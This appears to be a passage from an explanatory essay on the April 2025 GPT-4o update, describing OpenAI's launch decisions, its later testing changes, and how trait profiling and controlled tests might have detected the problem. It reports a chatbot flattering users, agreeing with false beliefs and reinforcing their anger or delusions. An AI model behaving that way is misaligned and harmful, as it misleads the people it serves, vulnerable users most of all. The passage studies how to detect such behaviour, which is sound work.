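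OpenAI released the new version after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users.

According to a New York Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, users returned more often to the new version, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. Management released it anyway. The restored version had the problem too. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

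OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could block a launch even when user tests looked good. It promised to take its testers' impressions more seriously, to try some models on volunteers first, and to announce even subtle updates. It had already said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That August, OpenAI reported no rise in sycophancy in its warmer GPT-5, but Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that the company hadn't explained how praising a user's question differs from sycophancy.

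### What a trait profile would have caught

A trait profile would probably have flagged the April update. The forty traits in Feedback Forensics include complimenting the question, agreeing with the user, and reinforcing the user's anger or beliefs. If OpenAI had compared the new version with its predecessor on a few hundred prompts, several of these scores would very likely have risen. Those scores would have backed up the testers' vague impression with numbers, making it harder to overrule.

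Higher scores for compliments and agreement could not have shown harm on their own, because they don't measure whether the praise was deserved or the user was right. One trait does cover agreeing with a user who is wrong, but the judge would need to see the user's message and know the correct answer. Few everyday prompts come from people experiencing delusions. Preference data would not have shown the harm either, since raters in some datasets favour the more empathetic reply.

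Even a reliable link between warmth and harm wouldn't show that one causes the other. Suppose users give a thumbs-up both to praise and to agreement. A reward based on their votes will increase both, even if neither affects the other. In that case, making the model sound cooler would remove the praise but leave the harmful agreement. If warmth itself produces the agreement, as the warm copies suggest it can, a cooler tone should reduce both. The profile of the April update would look the same in either case.

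A trait that accompanies harm without causing it can still be a useful warning, but developers can't rely on it once they train the model to change that trait. Training a model to give fewer compliments would lower its compliment score even if it still endorsed false beliefs. Harm can also change while tone stays the same. For example, GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on detecting crises but about the same on empathy.

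OpenAI could have checked for harm by giving both versions of GPT-4o the same 500 medical questions, once as written and once with a message from a sad user who states a false belief, and counting the extra errors. To find out whether warmth caused those errors, it would also have had to train copies of the model that differed only in tone.
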